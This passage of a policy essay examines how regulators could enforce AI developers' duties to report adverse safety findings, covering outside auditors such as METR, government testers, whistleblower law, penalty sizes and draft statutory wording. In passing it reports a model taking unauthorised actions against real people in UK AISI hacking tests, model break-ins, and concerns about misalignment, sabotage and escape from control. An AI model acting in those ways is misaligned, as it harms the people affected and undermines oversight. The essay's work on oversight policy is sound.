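The FTC can use these demands to obtain findings that no reporting law covers. It also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations, and if those include evaluators, it can compare their copies of the test results with the developers'. But it sent the demands after a summer of publicly reported break-ins, when it knew what to ask about, whereas nobody would have known to ask about the January panel. The FTC is also looking for harm or deception affecting consumers, so it might not be interested in an alarming result from a model that no consumer has used.

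### What METR could see at Anthropic

An outside auditor with wide enough access can find things nobody thought to ask for. METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is the best public evidence of how much that access matters.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report only on the company's internal version of the report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

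The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The broad wording for safeguard failures requires a developer to report that a safeguard is materially less effective than the developer has told the public, so Anthropic might well have had to report those examples.

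METR's November work on automated research found a subtler difference. Anthropic's public claim was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

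The October review could test whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its internal report, but not whether that report had left anything out, which is what a regulator enforcing a reporting duty most needs to know. METR has sometimes received a little more information. For a review of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version and answers to about two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. METR has also disagreed with a company that gave it access. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

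Anthropic has since gone much further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team's six members have office space, company hardware and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, but it could redact the November assessment, and did so heavily. An auditor with this kind of access could read the biologists' ratings without asking for them, or hear about the panel in casual conversation with staff.

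Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Access also varies between developers. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

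A law could deal with most of this by letting the authority approve the auditor, stopping the developer from ending the arrangement without permission, and allowing redactions only in the public version. But it could not quickly produce more qualified auditors, and the people who understand these models best will often have friends or former colleagues at the companies that build them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science can't yet support the kind of auditing people are discussing. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good reason not to ask auditors to certify that a model is safe. But an auditor enforcing a reporting duty has the easier job of checking whether the developer reported what it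 found, and could do much of that today with the register, the transcripts and the file of decisions.

### Government testers

A government that runs its own tests doesn't depend on the developer to report the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published these results itself. If a developer had hidden similar behaviour, a test like this would probably have exposed it.

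Small tests are much worse at finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 runs is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. At the rate Anthropic found in its July search, about 1 in 23,500, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

Evaluators stationed inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, could examine the developer's own tests and run new ones. They would have the powers of a regulator and, if the law provided for it, the same access as METR's team. But after a few years they might come to see problems the way the company does, or hope to work there. Rotating them between developers and restricting where they can work next would help.

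### Whistleblowers

Someone on the staff nearly always knows about a finding, so an employee is the best hope of uncovering a panel that left no records. California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. LawAI says all employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken a law, including SB 53 itself. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if their job involves "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase.

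Suppose someone tells California's attorney general about the January panel.

| Who tells | Protection under California law |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher at the developer | Yes, if the researcher reasonably believes there is a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| An employee in marketing | Only if the employee reasonably believes the company broke a law, for example by publishing a misleading system card |
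| A contractor who runs tests for the developer | Probably none, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| One of the five outside biologists | None |

Safety researchers have less whistleblower protection than they seem to. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count as catastrophic, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A researcher reading a transcript can't easily estimate how many people a model might help to kill, and could lose both the protection and their job by guessing wrong.

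SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent. A covered employee also can't report a catastrophic risk to Cal OES unless the company has broken a law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and brief their boards on it every quarter, but the Act doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying to identify who used it. An employee who uses the channel in good faith but lacks "reasonable cause" may have no claim under the Act if the company finds out and retaliates.

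The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A lawsuit can be more effective for the employee, because a court can award damages or order the company to stop, and the Act shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

Employees need clearer rules too, not only contractors and evaluators, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they mishandled sensitive information. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. Outsiders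 can't easily tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) observes that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

A company could say the same of almost anyone who took a test result to a regulator, since test results are sensitive information. The law should provide that giving a finding to the authority never breaches a duty of confidence, and it should explicitly cover contractors and outside evaluators. An adverse-finding duty would itself help employees. If withholding the panel's ratings were illegal, the person in marketing could report it under California's existing law without having to estimate how many people might die.

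### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose silence about a finding is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because reporting it would delay a release by a month. If the developer thinks the authority has a one in ten chance of finding out, and cares only about money, the law deters it only if

0.1 × penalty > $50 million, so the penalty must exceed $500 million.

Better checks reduce that figure quickly. With a 50% chance of discovery, a penalty of just over $100 million is enough. The next table keeps the chance of discovery at 10% and assumes the developer stays silent for a year.

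| Penalty rule | Maximum after a year | Expected cost at 10% | More than $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million per violation | $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| New York: $3 million for a later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | No |
| $27,500 a day, the higher rate in the DuPont case | $10 million | $1 million | No |
| EU: 3% of turnover, for a company with €20 billion | €600 million | €60 million | Yes, narrowly |
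| $5 million a day | $1.8 billion | $183 million | Yes |

California's cap would not deter this developer even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum would, but only if the Commission could prove a breach of the Act itself and was willing to impose the whole amount. A daily penalty isn't enough by itself either. At $27,500 a day, the developer would have to stay silent for about 50 years before it owed $500 million.

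A large daily penalty gives a company that has already kept quiet for a while a reason to stay quiet. Suppose silence is worth $250,000 a day for 200 days and the penalty is $5 million a day. After 100 days, the company has gained $25 million and would owe $500 million if it confessed. If it stays silent for the other 100 days, it gains another $25 million and runs a 10% risk of owing $1 billion. Its expected net cost is then $75 million, so it will keep quiet.

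Cutting the penalty by 90% for a company that comes forward before anyone is investigating would change that. Confessing would then cost $50 million, less than staying silent any longer but still twice what the company gained by waiting. An amnesty like the EPA's audit programme is a more generous version of the same idea. It should happen only once, because companies that expect another will wait for it. Like any voluntary offer, it works least well on the findings a company most wants to hide.

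Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff, so they may report even when withholding would be more profitable. But courts and agencies are reluctant to impose enormous penalties for a missing document. The EPA settled with DuPont for about 9% of the theoretical maximum on a single count. A legislature would do better to raise the chance of discovery than to rely on enormous penalties.

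### The reward for not looking

A developer can avoid all of these checks by never running the test. This is the most serious problem with the duty, because it punishes companies for what they know, and so falls hardest on those that look most thoroughly. If the law made researchers stop looking for deception or hidden abilities, the public would be less safe than without the law.

Suppose a developer is considering an extra biology test that costs $1 million. It thinks there is a one in five chance that the test will reveal something reportable and cause a delay costing $50 million. The expected cost of the test is therefore $11 million. The test might also prevent a disaster, but a company under pressure to release a model may give that little weight.

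**A duty to test** is the most direct remedy. If the law required this biology test, the register would show when it was missing. If the authority noticed nine times out of ten, a penalty of a little over $12 million would make skipping the test unprofitable. But a developer can run a required test badly, and any fixed list of tests goes out of date. The authority would have to revise the list at least once a year and have auditors repeat a sample of the tests.

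**Liability for what a prudent developer would have known** covers tests that nobody thought to put on the list, but it deters much less reliably. In the biology example, the developer would pay only if the danger existed (a one in five chance) and came to light (perhaps a one in ten chance), so the penalty would have to exceed $550 million. Courts might also decide in hindsight that a test was obvious because of what happened later. Comparing the developer with what other leading developers were testing for at the time would be fairer, but it would give the whole industry a reason to be slow in adopting a revealing new test.

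**Protection for prompt reporters** gives developers less reason to avoid finding problems. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published detailed accounts of their models' break-ins before the FTC sent its demands. The FTC may have had good reasons for choosing them, but a lawyer at a company that had published less could conclude that publishing was a mistake. The law could forbid the authority to penalise a developer merely for having made the finding. It should not protect a developer that reports a danger and then ignores it, or one whose model goes on to hurt people, because developers could then escape penalties just by filing a short notice.

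The duty to test should be the main measure, with liability as a backstop for obvious omissions. Protecting those who report promptly has little downside for the public and makes both easier for developers to accept. None of these measures would make a reluctant company want to look for problems, but developers also test for their own reasons. They want to know whether the model works, whether it will hurt customers, and whether a rival is about to embarrass them.

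### A narrow and a broad wording

A narrow provision would rely on records, inspections and employees:

> A frontier developer must keep for five years the records of its safety tests and a dated record of each decision not to report a finding, with the reasons for it. Every six months a named officer must certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the developer has reported everything this Act requires. The authority may inspect these records on written notice and may subpoena documents and testimony. No employer may retaliate against an employee who gives the authority information about a suspected breach.

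A broad provision would add the register, the auditors, a duty to test and a penalty that grows:

A frontier developer must register each planned safety test with the authority before the test begins and record the result afterwards. It must run the tests that the authority lists each year, with enough skill and effort to reveal what the model can do. It is liable for failing to report what a prudent developer would have found. An auditor approved by the authority must have the same access as the developer's own risk staff and must report suspected omissions directly to the authority. The developer may not redact anything the auditor sends to the authority. Protection from retaliation extends to contractors and outside evaluators, and no confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving a finding to the authority. For each day it withholds a report, the developer owes a penalty of up to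 0.01% of its annual worldwide revenue. The authority must reduce the penalty by 90% if the developer reports before an investigation begins. The authority may not penalise a developer merely for making a finding that it reported on time.

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 0.01% is $5 million a day, while a start-up with $100 million would owe $10,000.

Under the narrow wording, an inspector who visited in April, a month after the model's release, would find the January ratings if the developer had kept honest records. Under the broad wording, the panel would have been in the register before the biologists started work, and the authority could have asked for the result in February. If the developer had never recorded the panel, neither an inspection nor the register would be likely to reveal it. The authority would then depend on one of the five biologists to report it, and only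 the broad wording protects them. A legislature that found the broad wording too expensive could leave out the resident auditor at first, but it should keep the protection for outside evaluators, which costs almost nothing.
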